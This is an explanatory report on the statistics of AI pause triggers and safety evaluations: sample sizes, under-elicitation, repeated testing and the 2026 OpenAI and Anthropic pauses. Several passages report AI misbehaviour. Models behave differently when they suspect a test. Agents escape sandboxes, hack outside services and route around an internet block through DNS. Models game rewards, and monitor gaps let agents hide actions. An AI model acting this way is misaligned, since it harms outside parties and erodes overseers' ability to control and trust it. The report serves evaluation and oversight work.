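|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% | 96.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67.0% | 96.1% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% |

Even the strictest trigger, which halts work after a single harmful reply, would detect a model with a harm rate of 0.1 percent only 41 percent of the time on AdvBench. That model would give about 100 harmful replies to 100,000 such requests. To keep the chance of wrongly certifying a model below 5 percent, a developer needs about 300 prompts if the harm rate is 1 percent, 3,000 if it is 0.1 percent, and 30,000 if it is 0.01 percent.

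A developer that sees no harmful replies in *n* independent trials can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. This is the *rule of three*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out for medicine in 1983. It follows from setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p*. If a model gives no harmful replies on AdvBench, the upper bound is 0.57 percent, or about 1 reply in 174. That supports the conclusion that the rate is below a limit of 1 percent, but doesn't settle whether it is below a limit of 0.1 percent.

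Kaur also argues that calling safety benchmarks worthless is an overcorrection. Suppose a developer thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.5 percent. A clean result on AdvBench cuts the probability of the higher rate from 50 percent to about 7 percent. But if the two possible rates are 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent, the same result cuts it only to about 43 percent.

These calculations depend on assumed harm rates. Kaur, who works at a security company's research laboratory, did not measure them in any model. Kaur describes the true rates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers as "contested and largely unmeasured". SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, so its place in the table shows only what a test of that length could detect.

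The figures assume independent prompts, which makes them too optimistic. If AdvBench consisted of families of 25 similar prompts, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, its 520 prompts would provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The test prompts must also resemble real requests, because a clean result on one kind of prompt puts no upper bound on the harm rate for another.

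#### Better evidence than a longer list

For very rare harms, lengthening the list of prompts soon becomes impractical. Kaur instead proposes a procedure that separates dangerous models from acceptable ones more sharply, such as a campaign in which an expert adapts each attack to the model's last reply. If such a campaign would succeed against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones, one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If the prompts in a fixed benchmark drew harmful replies at rates of 0.1 percent from dangerous models and 0.05 percent from acceptable ones, the benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence.

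But the campaign must fail against acceptable models. If it succeeded against 85 percent of them, one failure would reduce the odds of danger by only a third. To learn how often the campaign succeeds against dangerous models, a developer has to try it on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the success rate.

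Developers can also use statistical methods to decide when to stop testing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a method that keeps updating an upper bound on the probability of a kind of failure the testers haven't yet seen. Testing ends when the bound falls below a threshold chosen in advance, and the method limits the chance of stopping too early. A developer could use this to reverse the usual burden of proof, so that release waits until there is enough evidence of safety.

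### Testers who don't get the best out of a model

Chance can push a score up or down, but *under-elicitation*, where testers fail to draw out what a model can do, mostly pushes it down. This happens when they give the model poor tools, too little computing time or unhelpful instructions. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that the software around a model and the effort spent on it can substantially change the result on the same benchmark. Its experiments used a deliberately simple set-up with large computing budgets, and it describes the results as a conservative lower bound on what more computing can achieve.

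Testers can easily miss an ability that a model has, and a determined attacker may work harder than they did to find it. Testers will seldom credit a model with an ability it lacks, unless the model cheats or the answers were in its training data.

Under-elicitation has much the same effect as raising the limit. Suppose the testers in the invented example draw out only five-sevenths of the forbidden answers that skilled users could get. The dangerous model's expected score falls from 7 to 5 percent, and the test detects it 55 percent of the time, down from 90. The harmless model's expected score falls from 3 to about 2.1 percent, and its false-alarm rate drops from 8 to about 1 percent. The developer would see few alarms, most of them true, and might conclude that the test was working well.

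### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they suspect a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7, which found such remarks in roughly 9 percent of transcripts from one evaluation of the model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model because the model voiced such suspicions too often for the results to be reliable. A hard trigger allows no such refusal unless the rule says what should happen when a test is invalid.

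*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models controlling robots will carry out hazardous tasks, gives some idea of how much suspicion of a test might affect a score. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which its reasoning showed such suspicion, and in 39 percent of the others. A limit of 30 percent would fall between the two rates. All three open-weight models in the comparison acted unsafely less often when their reasoning showed suspicion.

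This doesn't prove that suspicion made the models safer. The most obviously dangerous tasks may be the easiest both to recognise as tests and to refuse. *SayDo* found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one of its episodes, the model suspected a simulation and considered refusing, but reasoned that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured. Suspecting a test can therefore also cause a false alarm, if a model does something in a simulation that it would refuse to do in reality.

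Experiments that change a model's awareness directly are better evidence, but their results conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. It also cites a 2026 experiment on open-weight reasoning models in which similar changes had at most small effects on their answers. In both kinds of experiment, a model could still recognise a test without writing about it.

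The concern is greatest when a developer trains a model to improve the behaviour that the test measures. *The Evaluation Differential* notes that OpenAI's training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising tests, in which case the score would fall below a limit without an equal fall in danger.

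### Too many pauses or too few?

If chance is the only source of error and few models are dangerous, the critics are right that noisy scores cause more needless pauses than missed dangers. With 1 dangerous model in 20, the invented test produces 76 false alarms and 5 misses per 1,000 models. But if the testers draw out only five-sevenths of the forbidden answers, the same test, with the same base rate and limit, produces about 11 false alarms and 23 misses. A modest downward bias is therefore enough to make misses more common than false alarms.

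The direction of the bias depends on the indicator. Capability tests are prone to under-elicitation and to faulty items that reject correct answers, both of which make a model look less dangerous than it is. But tidy benchmark tasks may exaggerate what a model can do in real work, as Naam argued about time horizons. Behaviour tests can also err either way. An artificial conversation may provoke lies that would do no harm in a coding tool, as xAI argued in defence of Grok Code Fast 1, while a model that recognises the test may behave better than usual. For rare and catastrophic behaviour, misses are the larger problem because tests use too few prompts.

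Developers will also notice false alarms more easily than misses. A company knows about every pause because it bears the cost, and it may later find evidence that the model was harmless. After a miss, the company sees an ordinary passing score, and it may learn of the miss only if someone uses the model to cause harm and investigators trace the harm to it. A record of past alarms is therefore likely to contain most of the false alarms and few of the misses, which makes a trigger look more oversensitive than it is.

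## What does repeated testing do to the false-alarm rate?

A developer with a pause rule will test its models many times, during training, before release and after updates, and will usually track several indicators. Each check gives a harmless model another chance to cross a limit.

Suppose a harmless model crosses the limit with probability *a* on each check. It stays under the limit on all of *k* independent checks with probability (1 − *a*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*. The last column of the table corresponds to five indicators, each checked once a month for a year.

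| False-alarm rate per check | 12 checks | 60 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 63% | over 99% |
| 1% | 11% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 5.8% |

The 8 percent rate comes from the invented 200-question test, with its limit of 10 answers. If 1 model in 20 is dangerous, about 37 percent of alarms from a single check are true. After a year of monthly checks, nearly all of the 50 dangerous models in 1,000 will have set off an alarm, but so will about 600 of the 950 harmless ones. Only about 8 percent of the models that have set off an alarm are dangerous. At least for short tests, this makes the critics' argument that needless pauses would be frequent much stronger than a single test suggests. The 1,000-question version has a false-alarm rate below 0.1 percent, so a harmless model would have less than a 6 percent chance of setting off any alarm in 60 checks.

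### Checks that reuse the same questions

The formula assumes that each check is independent, but developers often reuse the same questions. If the set contains disproportionately many questions that a particular model answers badly, that model's risk score will be too high every time. Repeated checks then tend to make the same error, so extra checks add fewer new false alarms than independent checks would.

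In the coding data from Zhou and colleagues, about 74 percent of the variance in the median model's single-run score came from the choice of problems, and only the rest would change on a rerun. If the invented test behaved the same way, 12 runs on one unchanged model would produce at least one false alarm about 26 percent of the time, instead of 63 percent. For a model that changes between checks, the rate would fall between those two figures.

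Fewer false alarms over the year doesn't mean each alarm is more trustworthy. A harmless model that crosses the limit because of an unlucky set of questions will probably cross it again on the same questions, and the second alarm will look like confirmation. A biased grader has the same effect, even with new questions.

### The highest of several readings

Developers also run a test with several prompts or software set-ups and report the best result, to guard against under-elicitation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says the aim is to find the score that a motivated attacker could reach with a comparable amount of fine-tuning, prompting or computing. It cites a case where tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times. It also acknowledges that a score can always be improved,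 so testers have no obvious point at which to stop.

Some of the gain from picking the best result is luck. If ten set-ups are equally good and their errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest score averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. The figure is about 0.6 for two set-ups and about 1.9 for twenty. In the invented test, the standard error for the harmless model is 1.2 percentage points, so the highest of ten readings averages almost 4.9 percent when the true rate is 3 percent. The highest reading reaches the 5 percent limit more than half the time.

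A developer can remove this inflation by choosing the set-up on one group of questions and then scoring the model on another. The chosen set-up will keep its advantage on the new questions if it really draws more out of the model, but not if the advantage came from luck.

A developer that wants to avoid a pause can exploit the same arithmetic. The dangerous model, with a true rate of 7 percent, passes a single test 10 percent of the time. If the developer can draw ten new sets of questions and report whichever result it likes, it will get at least one pass about two times in three.

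#### Why a high score tends to fall on a retest

A score noticed because it is high will probably be lower next time. This is *regression to the mean*, which Francis Galton observed when he compared the heights of parents and children. *Implementation Science Workshop* gives the example of blood pressure. A very high reading usually combines a high true value with an upward error, and the next reading is unlikely to include as large an upward error.

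In the invented test, harmless models that set off the alarm score 5.4 percent on average. When retested on 200 new questions, they average 3 percent, and 92 percent of these models pass. Dangerous models that set off the alarm average 7.3 percent at first and 7 percent on the retest. A large drop on new questions is therefore a sign that the alarm was false, so some rules might require a confirming test before a pause. If the retest used the same questions instead, and errors were as persistent as in the coding data, the harmless models' average would drop only to about 4.8 percent.

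Regression to the mean can also make a useless safeguard look effective. Suppose a developer pauses after an alarm, retrains the model to refuse more requests, and tests it again on new questions. The score would probably have fallen even without the retraining. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that evaluators without an equivalent comparison group can easily mistake such a fall for the effect of a programme. An AI developer can make an unusually good comparison by keeping a copy of the unmodified model and retesting both versions together.

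### Dividing the error allowance

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*. The developer chooses the highest chance it will accept of any false alarm over the whole series, say 5 percent, and divides it by the number of checks to get the limit for each check. The chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the chances for each check, so it stays within 5 percent however the checks are correlated.

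Each check must then meet a stricter standard, which slows detection. The next table applies the correction to the 200-question test. The last column gives the average number of checks before a dangerous model sets off an alarm, if every check uses new questions.

| Rule | False-alarm rate allowed per check | Answers that trigger the alarm | Detection rate per check | Average checks to detection |
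|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8% | 10 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 5% over 12 checks | 0.42% | 14 | 54% | 1.9 |
| 5% over 60 checks | 0.08% | 16 | 33% | 3.1 |

With monthly checks, the strictest rule would delay the average alarm by about two months. If the developer reused its questions, the delay could be much longer, because a dangerous model that happened to look safe on those questions might pass every time.

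The Šidák correction instead solves 1 − (1 − *a*)^*k* = 5 percent for *a*. It is exact for independent checks and barely looser than Bonferroni. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends Šidák when an AI evaluation has fewer than 100 items and several confidence intervals must hold at once. It also notes that AI evaluations usually compare models on shared items, so the comparisons are correlated. Some methods estimate that correlation by repeatedly reshuffling or resampling the data, which can avoid an unnecessarily strict limit.

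A milder approach, the Benjamini–Hochberg method, accepts some false alarms but controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected proportion of false alarms among all alarms. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) used this method because 60 tests at the 5 percent level would yield about three false positives by chance. The method suits a researcher who can collect all 60 results before acting on any, but it suits a pause rule less well because the first alarm triggers a halt before the later results exist.

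### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Doctors running a trial face a similar problem when they look at the results while patients are still joining. They should stop if one treatment is clearly worse, but each look gives them another chance to be misled. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, reported a survey of cancer trials in which 33 of 40 investigators had analysed results before the trial ended. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

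Pocock calculated how often a trial of two equally good treatments would show a difference at the 5 percent level at least once if the data were tested repeatedly. The false-positive rate is 14 percent with five equally spaced tests, 19 percent with ten, and 37 percent with 100. If testing never stops, a false positive is certain. Ten independent tests would give 40 percent, but the rate in a trial is lower because each test includes all the earlier patients, which makes the results correlated.

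Peter Armitage had earlier worked out designs that test after every pair of patients. Pocock thought this impractical for cancer trials, where a response can take months to appear, and proposed testing after larger groups of patients, using the same stricter significance level each time. For ten looks at the data, testing at about 1 percent each time keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5 percent. A Bonferroni correction would use 0.5 percent, which is stricter than necessary because it ignores the correlation between looks. The investigators must decide the number of looks in advance.

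O'Brien and Fleming later proposed a boundary that changes as the trial goes on. *Group sequential analysis of marked point processes* explains that their thresholds are higher for the early analyses, which makes stopping early harder. With five looks, the first requires a p-value of about 0.000005 and the last about 0.041, while Pocock's rule requires 0.0158 at all five. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatments are equally good.)

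The choice of boundary can decide the result. Pocock illustrated his rule with a trial of two drug combinations for advanced lymphoma, in which the p-value at the fifth look was about 0.039. He judged the difference "interesting but inconclusive" because the p-value was above his rule's threshold of 0.0158. Under the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, the same data would have narrowly counted as a real difference. An AI developer that chose between these boundaries after seeing a score would keep the discretion over pausing that a hard trigger is supposed to remove.

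*Alpha spending* lets investigators change the number of looks as they go. They decide in advance how much of the 5 percent allowance they may have used by each stage, such as 1 percent by the time one-fifth of the data are in and 2 percent by two-fifths. They then calculate each boundary from what remains. An AI developer could use such a schedule to add an unplanned check after a worrying incident. But using more of the allowance early leaves less for later, when a more capable model may be more dangerous.

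The O'Brien–Fleming boundary fits a pause rule poorly for a related reason. A trial loses little by being slow to act on data from a handful of patients, but a developer may want to stop quickly when early evidence of danger is strong. Pocock also expected doctors' final decision to stop a trial to be subjective, with statistical evidence as a primary factor but not the only criterion, unlike a hard trigger.

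### Control charts

Factories monitor processes that have no natural end, so they can't divide a fixed false-alarm allowance among a known number of checks. They use *control charts* and describe the false-alarm rate by the *average run length*, which is the average number of checks between false alarms. If each check independently has an 8 percent chance of a false alarm, the average run length is 12.5 checks.

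The basic control chart, named after Walter Shewhart, signals when a single reading lies more than three standard deviations from the normal level. About one in 370 harmless readings does this. The chart is slow to reveal a small lasting change because a single reading must cross the limit by itself.

A *cumulative sum* or CUSUM chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations instead. For an upward change, its running total is

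*C*ᵢ = max(0, *C*ᵢ₋₁ + *y*ᵢ − *k*)

Here *y*ᵢ is the latest reading, measured in standard deviations from the normal level, and *k* is an allowance that stops ordinary noise from accumulating. The chart signals when the total passes a limit *h*. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the two charts using *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5.

| Lasting change, in standard deviations | Shewhart: average readings to a signal | CUSUM: average readings to a signal |
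|---|---|---|
| None (false signal) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM has fewer false signals and still responds about four times as fast to a change of one standard deviation. With monthly tests, it would detect that change in ten months instead of almost four years. It responds slightly more slowly to a large jump, so engineers often run both charts together. The chapter also describes giving CUSUM a head start after a process resumes, in case the repair didn't work. Starting the total at half the limit cuts the average detection time for a change of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.35, while the run between false signals falls only from 465 readings to 430. A developer could do the same when it resumes work after a pause.

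In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) recommends this kind of monitoring for deployed AI systems. Each interaction is scored for some property, such as whether the model wrongly complied with a request, and an alarm sounds when a statistic computed from the scores passes a threshold. The developer sets the threshold based on how the scores vary when nothing is wrong. Xie's suggested responses include recalibration, an audit, human review and suspending a particular feature. All of these are far less disruptive than halting development, so more frequent false alarms are easier to accept.

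These charts detect change, so a model that was dangerous from the start may produce no signal. They also need a stable baseline, and Xie points out that users, prompts and models all change after deployment. A signal does not identify its cause with certainty. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* applied the method to hospital records of babies born in poor condition, and it advises beginning every investigation by checking the data.

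Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, developed newer charts that guarantee a minimum average run length even when the user doesn't know the exact distribution of the readings. That guarantee still permits a false alarm eventually. A developer can try to limit the probability of ever having one, but *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that this stricter aim often makes real changes take longer to detect.

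### Tests that stay valid at every look

Companies that run experiments on their websites often watch the results and stop when they see a significant difference. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) report in *Always Valid Inference* that this can more than double the false-positive rate by 10,000 observations. Their remedy is a p-value that stays valid however the user decides when to stop. If there is no real difference, the probability that this p-value is 0.05 or less at that point is at most 5 percent. The testing company Optimizely employed or retained them to work on the remedy.

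One such test uses a running likelihood ratio, which compares how well two hypotheses explain the replies so far. In the invented example, the dangerous model is 7/3 times as likely as the harmless one to answer a forbidden question and 0.93/0.97 times as likely to refuse. The developer starts the ratio at 1 and multiplies it by the matching factor after each reply. If the model is harmless, the expected value of the ratio stays at 1 however long the test runs, so the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A developer that sounds the alarm at 20 therefore keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5 percent.

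Four answers in the first 13 questions would trigger this alarm. Half of the dangerous models would trigger it within about 120 questions, and about 73 percent within 200. A fixed 200-question test with a limit of 11 answers has a similar false-alarm rate (4 percent) and a higher detection rate (83 percent). This alarm is therefore less sensitive at 200 questions, but it lets the developer stop early or continue. If the developer continues with new questions, it will eventually detect every model whose true rate is 7 percent.

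Johari and colleagues replace the single alternative rate with a weighted mixture of possible rates, because a tester doesn't know how large the difference will be. *CELEUS* (2026) applies related methods to language models, and combines them with choosing the most informative questions and using predictions from cheaper models. But an always-valid test covers only one question about one model, so a developer that runs a separate test for each of 12 models still has 12 chances of a false alarm and has to divide its false-alarm allowance among the tests.

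### When capability is rising

All these false-alarm rates depend on the assumption that a harmless model stays equally harmless from one check to the next. For capability indicators, successive models usually get closer to being dangerous, so an alarm may be early rather than wholly mistaken.

Suppose the true rate in the invented test starts at 3 percent and rises by half a point a month, and the model line becomes dangerous when the rate reaches 7 percent, after eight months. The developer checks it every month with 200 new questions. An exact reading would reach the 5 percent limit in the fourth month, but with noisy readings the first alarm comes after 2.8 months on average. Noise therefore brings the alarm forward by a little over a month, and the other four months of warning come from setting the limit below the dangerous level.

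A correction for repeated tests looks much less attractive in this case.

| | Limit of 10 answers | Limit of 14 answers (corrected for 12 checks) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm in a year if the rate stays at 3% | 63% | 4% |
| Average warning before danger if the rate rises | 5.2 months | 2.0 months |
| Chance of no alarm before the danger arrives | 0.2% | 24% |

The correction almost eliminates false alarms if progress has stopped, but if progress continues, it shortens the warning by three months and gives no warning for about a quarter of the dangerous model lines. The critics' strongest figures on repeated testing therefore apply best to indicators with no upward trend, such as the rate at which a finished model lies, and less well to a capability that doubles every few months. But an early alarm about such a capability becomes a false alarm if progress stalls.

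Some developers set early alarms on purpose. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* explains that developers can't run evaluations constantly, so they leave a safety buffer, measured in months or computing power, between the score that triggers preparations and the dangerous level. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind's framework calls these trigger scores "alert thresholds", which are meant to show when a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment. If progress outpaces the buffer, the company may test more often or move the thresholds. The same review gave the company only 10 percent for evaluation frequency, partly because the framework doesn't state the buffer's size.

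Testing more often also creates more chances for a false alarm. No AI developer is known to have publicly stated a correction for repeated tests in its pause or safety limits, although the long system cards that accompany new models could contain one.

#### How late can an alarm be?

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled the opposite error, an alarm that comes after the danger. They put danger on a single scale and gave the tests a detection rate *r* at each level. If the danger threshold is *y*\* and the model has reached level *y*, the chance that the tests have still not revealed the crossing is

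exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*

If the detection rate is constant, this chance shrinks exponentially as the model moves further past the threshold. How well the tests cover the levels just above the threshold therefore matters most.

In an illustration by Bova and colleagues, capability is measured on a scale from 0 to 10 and rises by one level per time step, and the threshold is 5. Tests with a high detection rate take 0.5 steps on average to reveal that capability has crossed the threshold. Tests with a quarter of that rate take 1.5 steps, and miss the crossing slightly less than 10 percent of the time. If evaluators have few tests for dangers above level 6, the weaker tests miss the crossing 40 percent of the time. The stronger tests miss it only about 10 percent of the time, because they usually reveal it between levels 5 and 6.

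When the threshold lay beyond the well-tested range, both kinds of test missed the crossing more than 80 percent of the time. A two-month limit would similarly have been beyond the range that METR's older task set tested well. But if all the tests are above the threshold, evaluators can't see the trend leading up to it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing resources between the current frontier and more severe dangers.

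The model's numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the detection rates of real tests in a form it could use. The model also assumes that tests never produce false positives, so it can show how late an alarm may be but not how early. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that false positives are plausible in practice. They also warn that a developer under a tight deadline may dismiss a true alarm as a false positive and run new tests to justify the dismissal.

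## What does a needless pause cost, and what does a missed danger cost?

An alarm that is probably false can still justify a pause, if carrying on with a dangerous model would do far more harm than halting a safe one. To decide, a developer has to compare the harm from each mistake, but nobody has measured either well. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work in 2026, and their accounts give some idea of the scale of the losses, although neither account includes a dollar figure.

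### What a developer loses in a pause

A pause in training doesn't stop revenue from products already on sale. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that other research and customer-facing product work continued during OpenAI's August pause. Alaga and Schuett were describing a much broader halt, in which the developer also restricts access to models already in use, when they wrote of losing up to billions of dollars in revenue.

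The most obvious cost of a training pause is idle computing capacity. Suppose a cluster of computers costs $10 million a day (an invented figure) and the developer halts training for 11 days. The bill is $110 million, but if 60 percent of the machines do other useful work, the developer wastes only $44 million. OpenAI used a vast amount of computing power to have AI agents search its training systems for weaknesses, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

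A pause can also delay products. The delay may be shorter than the pause if something else, such as safety testing, would have held up the release anyway. It may also be longer, because work doesn't restart all at once. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published after a two-week training pause, reported that a significant number of projects on the company's Astra model were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

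A company that pauses may lose ground to rivals. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the slowdown could put OpenAI and Anthropic on different release schedules just as both prepared to sell shares to the public. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report.

A broad halt also interrupts safety research, including experiments that could show whether the alarm was true. Anthropic's pause, for example, stopped external tests of how well its unreleased models can hack. A developer can limit this loss by restarting safety work first, as OpenAI set out to do in August.

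Lost credibility is the hardest harm to estimate. If a pause turns out to be needless, staff and investors may resist the next one. But a developer also loses credibility when it doesn't pause and its model does harm, so the comparison should count lost credibility for both errors.

Safeguards that a developer adds during a pause can eventually cost more than the pause. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the inference computing (the computing used to run models) that it covers. At that rate, ten weeks of monitoring uses as much of this computing as a complete two-week halt would leave idle. But an estimate of what a pause costs should exclude the cost of monitoring, because a developer can add monitoring without pausing.

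### The pauses of 2026

The table lists the main halts the two companies disclosed in the second half of the year. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

| Halt | What prompted it | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: training | An attack by its agents on another company, and early evidence about Astra | RL on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August |
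| OpenAI, August: Astra | Tests and expert opinion on Astra's hacking ability | Astra work without stricter security controls | Several weeks for some work |
| Anthropic, summer | Unauthorised access to real computers during tests | Higher-risk RL and some hacking tests | Several weeks for the RL |
| OpenAI, September | An agent that got around an internet block | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days |
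| OpenAI, September: GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests | The planned release | Open-ended |

Most of these halts followed an incident, and the others followed tests that staff had to interpret. As far as the companies have said, none began because a score crossed a preset threshold. The halts are therefore better evidence about the losses a pause causes than about how often such a threshold would trigger one.

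#### Astra's hacking ability

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

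OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI paused only the internal work on the model that didn't meet its stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. This precautionary activation was therefore only partly automatic, because people had to judge from the tests whether the requirement applied.

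OpenAI confirmed the Critical level 25 days later in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

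The caution in August therefore proved right. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, it would have kept weaker controls around a Critical model for more than three extra weeks. But one case can't show how often such caution is justified, and OpenAI was judging its own model. It said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but did not estimate the loss.

A model that can attack also won't necessarily do so unprompted. OpenAI built a simulation that tempted models to break into surrounding systems instead of solving a hard or impossible task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. Astra may be much less prone to attack, or it may have recognised the test.

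#### The August training pause

In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with four other services that OpenAI did not name. This attack and the early evidence about Astra led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release for two weeks. It used the time to isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring. The largest planned run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

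OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". That covers the engineering work as well as the pause, so we can't tell from it how much was due to the two idle weeks.

If anything, this pause was too short or too narrow. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that OpenAI's security upgrades after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

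#### The September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training was searching a stored copy of the web for information about the author of a blog post. When its searches failed, it looked for a way onto the live internet and found one through the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes how the agent used this route to reach a public chatbot. After the chatbot correctly named the capital of France, the agent sent it 18 more questions, most of them containing clues from the task.

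OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, but it stopped the run, gave up training that model, and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI had argued that the training was safe by assuming that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The agent had shown that OpenAI couldn't rely on its internet block, even if the questions themselves did little harm.

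OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's figure of 11 days, counted from the date of the incident. OpenAI stopped the affected run first and decided on the wider pause afterward, so some work may have stopped for less than 11 days.

The pause looks worthwhile in hindsight. OpenAI had kept a few connections to its training systems for purposes such as logging, and its testing agents found weaknesses in almost every one. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI's summary, which mentions previously unknown software flaws and ways to escape from virtual machines, the simulated computers meant to contain an agent. The agents found no easy way to reach the internet without the monitors detecting them. OpenAI could have searched for these weaknesses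 without pausing, but models in training might then have exploited them before engineers fixed them.

Outsiders have only partly checked this account. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

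#### The GPT-6.1 Astra release

Holding back a finished model has different costs from pausing training. The developer can keep training other models but earns nothing from a product it has already paid to build. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

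OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company had held back. OpenAI acknowledged that its new safety requirements slow releases, but argued that they let it proceed with more confidence. Outsiders would need to see the test results and know how the model would have behaved in real use to judge whether this alarm was true.

#### Anthropic's partial pause

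Anthropic reported on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during tests. A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company responded by halting outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly halting its own. For several weeks it also paused its higher-risk RL environments, the sets of tasks and scoring rules in which a model practises. By 31 August most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review. Anthropic did not estimate the cost. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* describes the RL pause as similar to OpenAI's but apparently smaller.

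Anthropic had already made narrower stops that year. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had started to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or scoring that a model could cheat. These interruptions were fairly minor and uncovered many real faults.

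A separate security drive that spring disrupted product work more. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. A slowdown can therefore delay a lot of work even if no computers sit idle.

### What a missed danger costs

The incidents of 2026 show only the milder consequences of missing a danger. The Straits Times reported that by October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI also had to investigate the activity, strengthen its systems and pause its training. A developer that carries on after a warning may still have to pause later, after the damage has been done.

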